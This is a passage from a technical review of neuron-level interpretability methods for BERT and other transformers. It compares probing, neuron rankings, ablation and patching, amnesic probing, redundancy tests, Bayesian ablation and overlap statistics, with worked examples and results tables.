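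Accuracy is a poor guide for reasons besides memorisation. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found that a probe on 100 random neurons from one layer of pre-trained BERT averaged 92% accuracy in recognising individual parts of speech, compared with 95% to 98% for 100 neurons chosen by four ranking methods. They therefore scored six methods by how far each agreed with the others. Probeless agreed most and Gaussian least. But methods can agree on neurons that are easy to read even if the model doesn't use them.

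### Changing the neurons that a ranking selects

Antverg and Belinkov tested which neurons the models use by changing the top neurons while the model was running and recording the word it then predicted. They did this for English, Spanish and French. The model could see the original word and normally reproduced it. A successful change would alter only the chosen attribute, so turning "makes" into "made" would count, but turning it into "prepared" would not.

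In most configurations, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase the number of errors. Once 600 to 700 neurons had been set to zero, the model made many errors, but most of the words it predicted were meaningless punctuation.

Shifting the neurons towards another label worked much better. To change a word from label $z$ to label $z'$, Antverg and Belinkov set

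$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i \bigl(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\bigr)$$

for each chosen neuron. The factor $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the top neuron to 0 for the last in the ranking. With the top 50 probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, this changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% were the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero gave 1% and 0%.

The table shows how often shifting neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT changed only the intended attribute. Each figure is from the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number shifted in brackets.

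| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish tense | 31% (130) | 18% (70) | 33% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |
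| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

Across all three layers, the probeless ranking came first in 19 of 24 configurations, although it usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests. The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing small groups of neurons but generally the worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

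However, the comparison favours the probeless ranking. The shift is proportional to the difference between the two labels' averages, and the probeless ranking selects the neurons where that difference is largest. For an attribute with two labels, no other ranking can move the vector further with the same number of neurons. The probeless ranking's larger effect may therefore come partly from a larger shift. Antverg and Belinkov criticise the same kind of bias in probing, where the test resembles the method that produced the ranking. A fairer test would give every ranking a shift of the same total size. This objection applies less to the contrast between the linear and Gaussian rankings, since neither sorts neurons by the size of the shift.

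The probeless ranking's lead also depends on the model. On XLM-R, it beat the linear ranking in 11 of the 24 configurations, lost in 8 and tied in 5. It beat the other rankings in most tests on three single-language models.

### Removing a property altogether

An earlier method, amnesic probing, tests whether a model uses what can be read from a whole layer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's last-layer vectors, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this on what was left until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how much worse BERT predicted words and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

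In tests by Elazar and colleagues, removing information about coarse parts of speech from BERT reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information left word accuracy at about 94%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal reduced word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the phrase result shows only that BERT does not use them after the last layer.

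Repeated removal can also take out a lot of unrelated information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. They then tried two more precise methods. One removes a single direction per label, based on the difference between that label's average and the average of the rest. Removing fine-grained parts of speech this way reduced word accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random directions. This confirms that BERT uses parts of speech, but they did not repeat the experiment on phrase boundaries.

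### A label score is an exact sum

In a fine-tuned classifier, part of the question has an exact answer. The last step is linear, so one can calculate how much each of its input neurons adds to the margin between two labels. If $w_i$ is the difference between a neuron's weights for the two labels and $\bar{c}_i$ is its average activation over a set of texts, its contribution on a text $x$ is

$$g_i(x) = w_i \bigl(c_i(x) - \bar{c}_i\bigr)$$

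The contributions add up exactly to the difference between this text's margin and the average margin.

Subtracting the average matters because a neuron can add a large amount to every text's score without helping to tell texts apart. If a neuron has a weight of 0.4, an average activation of 5 and an activation of 5.5 on a particular text, the product of weight and activation is 2.2, but its contribution is 0.2.

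The contribution also shows why a readable neuron may matter little. Suppose a neuron's averages for the two labels differ by $d_i$, its activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ within each label, and the labels are equally common. A threshold halfway between the averages is right with probability $\Phi(|d_i|/2\sigma_i)$, but the neuron's average effect on the gap between the two labels' margins is $w_i d_i$. In this example, the less readable neuron has 25 times the effect:

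| | $d_i$ | $\sigma_i$ | $w_i$ | Accuracy alone | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Neuron B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 84% | 0.04 |

To measure how concentrated the decision is, one can turn the contributions into shares and calculate an effective number of neurons:

$$p_i = \frac{|g_i|}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

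If all 768 neurons have equal shares, the squared shares add up to $768 \times (1/768)^2 = 1/768$, so the effective number is 768. If one neuron has half the total and the other 767 divide the rest equally, each has a share of 1/1,534. The squared shares then add up to $0.25 + 767/1{,}534^2 \approx 0.2503$, and the effective number is about 4.

The decision can depend on more than four neurons even when the effective number is 4. In the second case, the top four neurons account for just over 50% of the total, and the rest is spread across the other 764. The share of the top few neurons is therefore worth reporting as well.

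A value well below 768 also does not by itself indicate concentration. If the weights and activations were independent draws from normal distributions centred on zero, the effective number would be about $768 \times 4/\pi^2 \approx 311$. The value can also be small for each text but large for the whole dataset, if the classifier uses different neurons for different texts.

No one appears to have published effective numbers for fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa classifiers. The closest evidence is in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, by Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021). They tested BERT classifiers for film-review sentiment and for abusive comments with only the five neurons that had the largest weights in the final linear layer, and with all neurons except those five. They also trained a new final layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and tested it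 with only its own five largest weights.

| Task | Original layer | Its top five only | All but its top five | New layer, top five only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.3% |
| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| Insults | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.8% |

For sentiment, five neurons are enough to predict the label, but the five with the largest weights in the original classifier are close to useless alone, and the classifier does just as well without them. This is strong evidence against explaining this classifier by its largest weights.

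The results for abusive comments are harder to interpret. The test sets contain equal numbers of both labels, so a classifier that gives every comment the same label is exactly 50% accurate. Dropping neurons can make a classifier do this by shifting all its scores in one direction, even if the remaining neurons still separate the comments well. Replacing each neuron's value with its average would avoid the shift.

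Contributions might select better neurons than weights do, since they also depend on how much each activation varies. A result from the decoder Gemma-2-9B is consistent with this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether the model will answer "True" or "False". Removing the 16 autoencoder features most aligned with the probe's weights flipped 6.1% of the answers, compared with 17.6% when the 16 features were chosen using their activations as well.

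### What contributions leave out

The sum is exact only for the neurons that enter the final linear layer. In the Hugging Face version of BERT, these are the outputs of the extra linear layer and tanh function, not the hidden dimensions of the CLS vector.

The tanh function makes the effect of one neuron depend on the others. Suppose its input is 3, with one neuron contributing 2 and another contributing 1. The output is 0.995. Removing only the first neuron lowers the output to 0.762, a loss of 0.23, and removing only the second lowers it to 0.964, a loss of 0.03. Those losses add up to 0.26, but removing both neurons lowers the output by the full 0.995, so there is no single correct way to divide the output between them.

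Earlier layers have many more such interactions. Layer normalisation divides each vector by the spread of all its coordinates, so changing one neuron rescales the others. Self-attention uses the activations to set how much weight each position gets, and every feed-forward block applies another nonlinear function. We can still calculate what a feed-forward neuron in layer 8 adds directly to the final vector if we hold the rescaling fixed, but this omits how the neuron changes what layers 9 to 12 compute.

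Even at the last step, a neuron can make a large contribution without being necessary. Replacing a neuron's value with its average changes the margin by exactly the neuron's contribution, so the label changes only if that contribution favours the predicted label and is larger than the margin. In the earlier example, the margin was 2.5 and the probability of "positive" was 92%. If the largest contribution is 1.0, replacing that neuron's value reduces the margin to 1.5 and the probability to 82%, so the classifier still labels the text positive.

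Contributions also don't show where else the information is available. In the earlier example, a layer's 768 neurons are nearly copies of each other. A head on that layer has an effective number of 1 if it puts all its weight on one neuron, and in the hundreds if it weights them all equally. Removing the chosen neuron reduces the first head to guessing, although the other 767 neurons still contain the label and a retrained head could recover it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports this pattern in small sequence models and in fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia language models. After the one direction that a probe relied on was removed, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, even where the model's own performance had fallen sharply.

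## What removing and swapping neuron activations can prove

In Jiang's experiments, removing one direction could harm a model without removing the information. To interpret such results, readers need to know what replaced the activations and whether the researcher retrained anything afterwards.

### Zero, mean, noise and patching

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.5 on every positive text and 4.5 on every negative one, and is added directly to the classifier's margin in favour of "positive". The rest of the classifier adds −4 on positive texts and −6 on negative ones, so the margin is 1.5 on positive texts and −1.5 on negative ones, and the classifier labels every text correctly. The table shows the effect of changing only this neuron.

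| New value of the neuron | Margin, positive text | Margin, negative text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.5 | −1.5 | 100% |
| zero | −4 | −6 | 50% |
| its average, 5 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| original plus noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 1.5 | about −1.5 | 100% |
| original plus noise, standard deviation 5 | 1.5 ± 5 | −1.5 ± 5 | 62% |
| value from a text with the other label | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |

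Zero ablation makes the neuron look essential, although the classifier can label every text without the information in it. The neuron's activation is never close to zero on real text, so setting it to zero pushes every text towards "negative". Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, unless the neuron's activations are centred there. Strong noise can cause the same problem, while weak noise, like the noise Wang and colleagues added to skill neurons, may leave most of the information in place.

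Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing an activation can do harm by deleting information about the text or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant value that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a decoder, with sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, their constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average activation. Most of the damage from using zero or the average was therefore due to spoofing.

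Mean ablation has other weaknesses. It deletes only what varies across the texts used to compute the average, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. An average over all film reviews removes the sentiment but keeps whatever marks the text as a film review. An average over positive reviews alone would leave a positive review's sentiment intact. The average may also be a value that the neuron rarely takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) show a RoBERTa neuron whose activations have one peak on each side of zero, though the activations of most neurons they examined cluster around zero.

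Patching gives each neuron a value it normally takes, but the combination of values can still be one the network never normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the vectors for one class fill a disc of radius 1, and two of them are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) relative to its centre. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

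Activations outside the normal range are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they are misleading if the new combination activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on real text. This happened in the earlier example, where a swap flipped the label through a coordinate that is otherwise constant.

### What retraining changes

Removing neurons tests whether a fixed classifier depends on them, while training a new head on the remaining neurons tests only whether those neurons still contain the task information. When the toy classifier that needs both its neurons loses one, its accuracy falls to 50%, but a new head with a threshold of 1 on the remaining neuron restores it to 100%.

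Retraining the whole encoder is a much weaker test of redundancy, because the encoder can relearn the task. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed groups of individual weights from image classifiers and retrained the rest. Within the largest 10% of weights, removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% did lasting damage, but accuracy almost fully recovered after other bands were removed. The recovery shows that the networks could work without those other bands, but not that the remaining weights held the same information before retraining.

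### AI-text detection in frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald used several of these tests on the same neurons. For each of six language models, they took 7,500 texts from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors of AI text. Half were written by people and half by the model, and they included news, book texts, reviews and Reddit posts. They trained two separate probes on the 9,216 hidden dimensions at the CLS token:

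- The selection probe has a strong $\lambda_1$ penalty. The 53 to 92 neurons with nonzero weights are the selected set. Over 15 runs on different splits of the data, 45 to 62 neurons were selected at least 12 times and form the stable set.
- The evaluation probe has only a $\lambda_2$ penalty and uses all 9,216 neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald kept it fixed while they changed its inputs.

Patching gave each human text the selected neurons' values from an AI text of the same kind, such as news for news, and was repeated with 20 random pairings. Mean ablation replaced the selected neurons' values with their averages. The table's figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

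| Model that wrote the AI texts | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, new probe on stable set | Human texts flipped, selected set | Human texts flipped, random set | Accuracy lost, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 1.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9 | 91.3 | 3.13 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| MPT | 97.2 | 94.4 | 1.52 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 97.1 | 93.4 | 1.73 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
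| LLaMA | 98.6 | 96.0 | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 90.5 | 86.5 | 8.15 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

Patching the selected set of neurons flipped 10 to 16 times as many human texts as patching random sets of the same size. Patching activations from human texts into AI texts flipped 0.65% to 5.74% of the AI texts, which is 7 to 12 times the random rate. Even the top-ranked neuron, patched alone, flipped at most 0.13% of human texts.

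In one example, patching 62 neurons raised the predicted probability that a human-written news article was AI text from 0.7% to 65.4%. But the same round of pairings flipped the prediction for only 47 of 750 human texts.

The chosen neurons also generalised partly to text from unfamiliar models. A probe using 91 to 125 neurons, chosen without any text from one family of models, reached 76.3% to 93.7% accuracy on that family, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for a probe using all the neurons.

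### Is the selected set sufficient?

Blicharz and Grunwald describe the selected neurons as sufficient to drive the probe's AI predictions. The stable set is clearly sufficient to predict the label. The patching results are much weaker evidence that the selected set can change the label, because 92% to 99% of human texts kept theirs after patching. The comparison with random sets shows that the selected neurons matter more than typical ones, but this is a lower standard than sufficiency.

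The evaluation probe is linear, so one can work out exactly what the flips mean. Let $a$ be the selected neurons' contribution to the margin, measured from their averages, and let $b$ be everything else. For a target text $t$ and a donor text $d$:

$$\text{original: } a_t + b_t \qquad \text{mean ablation: } b_t \qquad \text{patching: } a_d + b_t$$

Patching flips a human text's label to "AI" only if the evidence for "AI" in the donor's selected neurons outweighs the evidence for "human" in the target's other neurons. This happened in 1% to 8% of cases.

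Mean ablation can remove most of the margin without changing the predicted label. If the margin falls from $a_t = 2.4$ to $b_t = 0.1$, ablation has removed 96% of it without changing accuracy. This is one reason the results of such tests depend on the metric, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

Patching is also a larger change than mean ablation. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a neuron's average activation lies halfway between the averages for the two classes, so patching moves the margin twice as far on average. Blicharz and Grunwald summarise the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase", but this difference in size would by itself produce some of the contrast, and flip rates of 1% to 8% are too low to call the signal easy to inject.

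Together, the two tests support redundancy. The small loss under mean ablation shows that the other neurons usually favour the right label. The low flip rates show that they favour it strongly, since patching would flip most texts if the selected neurons carried most of the margin.

The best evidence that the stable set is "sufficient" comes from a further test, in which Blicharz and Grunwald kept the set's values and replaced all the other neurons with their averages, without retraining the evaluation probe. The probe was about 82% to 97% accurate, only 0.4 to 4.7 points below a new probe trained on the stable set. The stable set is therefore enough for the fixed probe to do well when the other neurons carry no information. But when the selected neurons conflict with the rest, the rest usually determine the label.

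However, the ablation result depends heavily on the probe. The $\lambda_2$ penalty spreads weight over many neurons, so ablating a few has little effect. The selection probe gives no weight to any neuron outside the selected set. If Blicharz and Grunwald had tested that probe instead, mean ablation of the selected neurons would have made its score the same for every text and reduced its accuracy to 50%, so the same neurons in the same frozen BERT would have looked indispensable.

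Scores for individual neurons provide evidence of redundancy that doesn't depend on either probe. Blicharz and Grunwald measured how often each neuron's activation was higher on a random AI text than on a random human one. This happened more than 70% or less than 30% of the time for 784 neurons for MPT and 491 for GPT-4. These neurons overlapped little with the selected sets. Many may be near-copies from neighbouring layers, but informative neurons far outnumber those in any selected set.

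Cohere is the exception, with only 38 such neurons and a loss of about one point under mean ablation. Blicharz and Grunwald take this as a sign that its signal is partially localised. But the full probe beats chance by 40.5 points on Cohere, and removing the selected neurons eliminates less than 3% of that advantage. More of Cohere's texts probably lie close to the boundary between the labels, where a small change can flip the predicted label.

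Blicharz and Grunwald made all these changes to stored activations, not inside a running BERT. They worry that mean ablation takes activations outside their natural range. This matters little for a linear probe, which has no hidden pathways that unnatural activations could trigger, but it would matter inside a fine-tuned encoder.

### One neuron at a time or many together

Removing neurons one at a time can miss all the redundant ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two logic gates. The toy classifier acts as an "or" gate when its threshold is 1 and as an "and" gate when its threshold is 2. A researcher who removes single neurons would find neither neuron in the "or" gate and both in the "and" gate. A researcher who inserts single values into a run that lacks both would find both neurons in the "or" gate and neither in the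 "and" gate.

When a component is removed from a running network, other components can also change their behaviour. In decoders, some attention heads contribute more when another head is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that such backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing one component would then show only about 30% of its normal contribution.

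*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares removing components one at a time with removing them together. Ye trained small four-layer decoders to sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Each decoder has 20 components: 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward blocks. Ye examined the components that ranked much higher by the size of their gradients than by the effect of removing them. Replacing one of these with its average output lowered accuracy by a mean of 3.1 points, while replacing all of them at once lowered it by 43.8 points.

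Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the average single loss. The separate losses would add up to about 6 points if two components were involved and about 12 if four were, so the joint loss is roughly four to seven times the sum. The single losses are low partly because Ye chose components whose separate removal ranked low in effect.

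The pattern varied widely between ten copies of the network trained from different random starts. In one copy, removing single components slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, removing single components lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by only 14. Single removals can therefore badly underestimate what a group does, but Ye removed whole components from decoders trained on an artificial task, so the experiment can't show how common this is among the neurons of an encoder classifier.

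Pochinkov and colleagues removed random neurons in steps of 10% from RoBERTa-large, an encoder they had not fine-tuned, and measured how often the model predicted a missing word correctly. They counted each output coordinate of an attention head as a neuron.

| Replacement | None removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 73.0% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| zero | 73.0% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
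| values from random or generated text | 73.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 2.3–7.6% |

Replacing activations with zeros or with their averages has similar effects here because most of these neurons are centred near zero. Values from unrelated text do far more damage when half the neurons are replaced, which fits Li and Janson's account of spoofing. RoBERTa lost about 30% of its accuracy when Pochinkov and colleagues replaced half the neurons with their averages, so the attention neurons are far from fully redundant for predicting words. Choosing between two labels requires much less information, so a fine-tuned sentiment classifier could be more robust.

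### A distribution over ablation masks

Single and joint removals are both special cases of a more general experiment that tests every possible combination. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, describe each combination by a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for every neuron they keep and a 0 for every neuron they set to zero. They measure the accuracy $p(m)$ with each mask, using a score that balances the two kinds of error, and convert it into a probability:

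$$P(m) = \frac{p(m)/(1-p(m))}{\sum_{m'} p(m')/(1-p(m'))}$$

Masks that preserve performance get a high probability. If a neuron is necessary, most of the probability goes to masks that keep it. If it is irrelevant, masks with and without it are equally likely. Nam and colleagues measure how spread out the distribution is by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m)$$

They also calculate each neuron's importance as 1 minus the entropy of its own 0-or-1 entry. A neuron kept half the time has an importance of 0, and one that is always kept has an importance of 1.

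To see how to read these numbers, suppose the toy classifier is right 95% of the time when it works (100% would make the formula divide by zero) and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Two neurons give four possible masks, so the maximum entropy is 2 bits.

| The classifier needs | Entropy | Importance of neuron 1 | Importance of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both neurons | 0.79 bits | 0.56 | 0.56 |
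| neuron 1 only | 1.29 bits | 0.71 | 0 |
| either neuron | 1.68 bits | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Higher entropy means that fewer neurons are individually needed, so it does not directly measure how distributed the information is. The fully localised case lies between two distributed ones in entropy. Redundant neurons also look almost as unimportant as irrelevant ones.

The problem is worse in a large layer. If one of 768 neurons alone determines the label, the entropy is 767.3 bits out of a possible 768. In the earlier example of 768 weakly informative neurons, removing half hardly affects accuracy, so nearly all masks are about equally likely and the entropy is again close to 768. The importance scores do distinguish the two cases, since only the localised layer has a neuron with a high score.

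Nam and colleagues tested the method on 24 units of a small feed-forward network that predicts the properties of 350 animals across 36 tasks, such as naming an animal's category. Knowing whether a single unit was kept reduced the uncertainty about which task the network was performing by about 4%, while knowing this for all 24 units reduced it by about 83%. The tasks therefore correspond to combinations of units rather than single units.

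Testing all combinations of 24 units takes about 17 million masks. For BERT's 768 hidden dimensions, it would take more than $10^{231}$, so researchers would have to sample the masks. Nam and colleagues suggest sampling methods for larger networks but have not yet applied them to a Transformer.

### Results that separate the readings

No single test can distinguish localised from redundant information, but a combination can. The table shows the expected results for a small set of neurons from which a probe can predict the label. "Replace" means replacing the neurons' activations with averages, and the classifier stays fixed except in the third column.

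| Reading | Replace the set | Replace the set, retrain the head | Replace everything else | Patch the set from the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | near chance | near chance | accurate | most labels flip |
| Redundant | little change | little change | fairly accurate | few labels flip |
| Mixed: copies exist, but the classifier relies on this set | near chance | recovers | accurate | most labels flip |
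| Readable but unused | no change | no change | near chance | no labels flip |

Blicharz and Grunwald's results fit the redundant row, at least for their evaluation probe. The sentiment classifier that Wong and colleagues studied is closer to the last row. It performed almost as well without its five neurons with the largest weights, and close to chance with only those five, though a shift in all the scores could explain the near-chance result.

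Real classifiers will often fall between the rows, because the results depend on the size of the set. A more informative experiment removes random groups of neurons of increasing size from the last layer, testing many different groups at each size. In the layer where a single neuron has all the information, removing a random half of the neurons leaves accuracy at 90% if that neuron remains and 50% if it doesn't, for an average of about 70%. In the layer with 768 weakly informative neurons, removing almost any random half leaves accuracy at about 91%.

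## Whether the chosen neurons are stable and specific to one class or task

Removing random groups of neurons shows how widely information about a label is spread, but explanations usually list particular neurons. Such a list is informative only if the same method would select roughly the same neurons again and different ones for another class or task. Researchers usually test this by counting how many neurons two lists share.

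### How much random lists overlap

Suppose someone draws $k$ neurons at random from $d$, then does so again. Each neuron on the first list has a probability of $k/d$ of being on the second, so the expected number of shared neurons is

$$k \times \frac{k}{d} = \frac{k^2}{d}$$

Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share 13 on average, give or take about 3. Two random lists that each contain 30% of a layer share, on average, 30% of their members.

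Many papers instead report the intersection over union, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of equal length share a fraction $s$ of their members, their intersection over union is $s/(2-s)$, so the same pair of lists looks less alike on this measure.

| Length of each list | Members shared by chance | Intersection over union by chance |
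|---|---|---|
| 30 of 768 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 100 of 768 | 13% | 0.07 |
| 30% of a layer | 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% of a layer | 50% | 0.33 |

The comparison of skill neurons across tasks avoids this problem because it correlates complete rankings, for which the chance value is zero.

### Lists ranked by the size of the activations

The top neurons for two classes of the same task can overlap a great deal. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) listed the top 30% of neurons for each class in five text-classification datasets. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, a decoder, the lists for positive and negative IMDB reviews overlapped by more than 60%. The researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it is on the lists of several classes, so they interpret this overlap as a high degree of polysemanticity.

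They don't define the overlap. If 60% is the share of members that the lists have in common, the value expected by chance is 30%. If it is the intersection over union, the lists share 75% of their members. Either way, the overlap is well above chance.

However, the ranking itself may produce much of the overlap, as in Fereidouni and colleagues' lists of the most active neurons. Haider and colleagues rank neurons by their average absolute activation on texts of a class. Consider three invented neurons whose activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class:

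| Neuron | Average, positive | Average, negative | Accuracy alone | Ranks high for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 5.0 | 54% | both classes |
| B | 2 | −2 | almost 100% | both classes |
| C | 2 | 0 | 98% | positive only |

Neurons A and B both rank high for both classes, so they would count as polysemantic, although neither encodes two unrelated concepts. Neuron A carries almost no information about the label. Neuron B separates the two classes almost perfectly, but it ranks high for both because the method ignores the sign.

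Neuron 675 in GPT-2 is like A. It is in the top 5% for all four AG News classes, and its activations for the four classes overlap completely. Neuron 480 is also on all four lists, but its activations partly separate the classes. Haider and colleagues also show several neurons in the top 5% for all 14 DBPedia classes. Fourteen random lists would almost never share a neuron, so these neurons probably have large values on almost any text. Haider and colleagues report that most of them still have different averages for different classes, so they may carry some class information on top of a large constant.

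Fan and colleagues propose correcting for such constants by subtracting each neuron's average on all other words. This would remove neuron A from both lists.

### Activation ranges

Haider and colleagues propose linking a class to a range of a neuron's activations instead of to the whole neuron. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts of one class, the range for that class is

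$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\; \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

They set $\tau$ to 2.5, which covers almost 99% of a normal distribution. To erase a class from the model, they set the chosen neurons to zero only when their activations fall within that class's range. They compare this with setting the same neurons to zero on every text.

Ranges this wide overlap unless the classes' average activations are far apart. Suppose a neuron's activations for each of two classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages differ by $D$. The table shows how many of the second class's activations fall inside the first class's range.

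| Distance $D$ | Accuracy of a threshold on this neuron | Second class inside the first class's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 69% | 93% |
| 2σ | 84% | 69% |
| 3σ | 93% | 31% |
| 5σ | 99% | 1% |

Even if a neuron predicts the label with 84% accuracy by itself, the range for one class includes most activations of the other.

The method is also bound to do less harm to other classes. It sets nearly all the chosen neurons to zero on a text from the target class, but fewer on a text from another class, because some activations fall outside their ranges. The same would happen with any neurons whose activations differ between classes, including a neuron that tracks a single quantity such as how positive a review is. Less harm to other classes is therefore not evidence that each range represents a separate concept.

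Haider and colleagues also measured how far classes overlap within single neurons. On AG News, overlap was below 25% for 52% of the comparisons in fine-tuned BERT, 23% in GPT-2 and 18% in Llama 3.2 3B, a decoder they did not fine-tune. On DBPedia, BERT's share was 86%. If these comparisons cover the whole layer, as they appear to, class information is available from a very large share of BERT's neurons, which fits the redundancy view.

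### Erasing a class from fine-tuned BERT

Haider and colleagues included fine-tuned BERT classifiers for all five datasets in their masking experiments. They also list DistilBERT among their models but give no masking results for it. For each class, they took the neurons at the CLS position in a layer near the output and set the half with the largest average activations to zero. They measured accuracy and confidence, meaning the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. The Emotions dataset consists of short texts, each labelled with one of six emotions.

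The table shows the average change in percentage points. All columns except the last are for setting whole neurons to zero.

| Dataset (classes) | Target class, accuracy | Target class, confidence | Other classes, accuracy | Other classes, confidence | Other classes, confidence, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | −27 | −59 | +1 | −7 | −1 |
| Emotions (6) | −30 | −61 | +1 | −27 | −7 |
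| DBPedia (14) | −5 | −78 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| IMDB (2) | −19 | −35 | +6 | −8 | +3 |
| SST-2 (2) | −5 | −31 | +3 | −5 | +4 |

Setting whole neurons to zero never lowered BERT's accuracy on the other classes, whichever class was the target, so there was no loss of accuracy for ranges to prevent. It did lower the classifier's confidence, most of all on Emotions. Both methods did about the same damage on the target class, as expected when the range covers nearly all of that class's activations.

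The effects are fairly specific to the target class, although lists of this length would share half their neurons even if they were chosen at random. Two lists can therefore share many neurons and still have different effects. The classification head can weight the same neuron differently for each class.

Results on tasks with only two labels are weaker evidence of specificity. If an intervention makes the classifier less likely to predict "positive", accuracy on negative reviews can only stay the same or rise. The gains of 3 to 6 points on SST-2 and IMDB may come from this shift.

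DBPedia gives the clearest sign of redundancy. Removing the chosen half of the neurons cut confidence in the target class from about 99% to 21%, but accuracy fell by only 5 points. With 14 classes, a label can have the highest probability at just 21%, and the right label still did almost every time. Haider and colleagues likewise conclude that many neurons in their fine-tuned models encode overlapping information. However, they don't report the effect of removing a random half, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered.

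Accuracy fell far more in the decoders. On DBPedia, setting whole neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the other classes by 15 points in GPT-2 and 91 in Llama. With ranges, the losses were 2 and 66 points. The headline claim that ranges reduce unintended harm by up to 25 points comes from this Llama result, so it doesn't describe encoder classifiers.

### Agreement between ranking methods

Different ranking methods may select different neurons from the same layer. Fan and colleagues compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons that six methods chose for parts of speech in pre-trained BERT. Their reported overlap of over 60% applies only to the closest pairs of methods. Linguistic correlation analysis shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the probeless ranking and up to 64% with a probe that uses only the $\lambda_1$ penalty.

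Across all the methods, agreement was much lower. A method's average intersection over union with the others ranged from 0.09 for the Gaussian ranking to 0.27 for the probeless ranking. A random ranking scored 0.02, as expected by chance for lists of these lengths. An average of 0.27 corresponds to two lists sharing about 42% of their neurons, and 0.09 to about 16%. Switching methods would typically replace more than half the list, although the methods agree with each other far more than a random ranking does.

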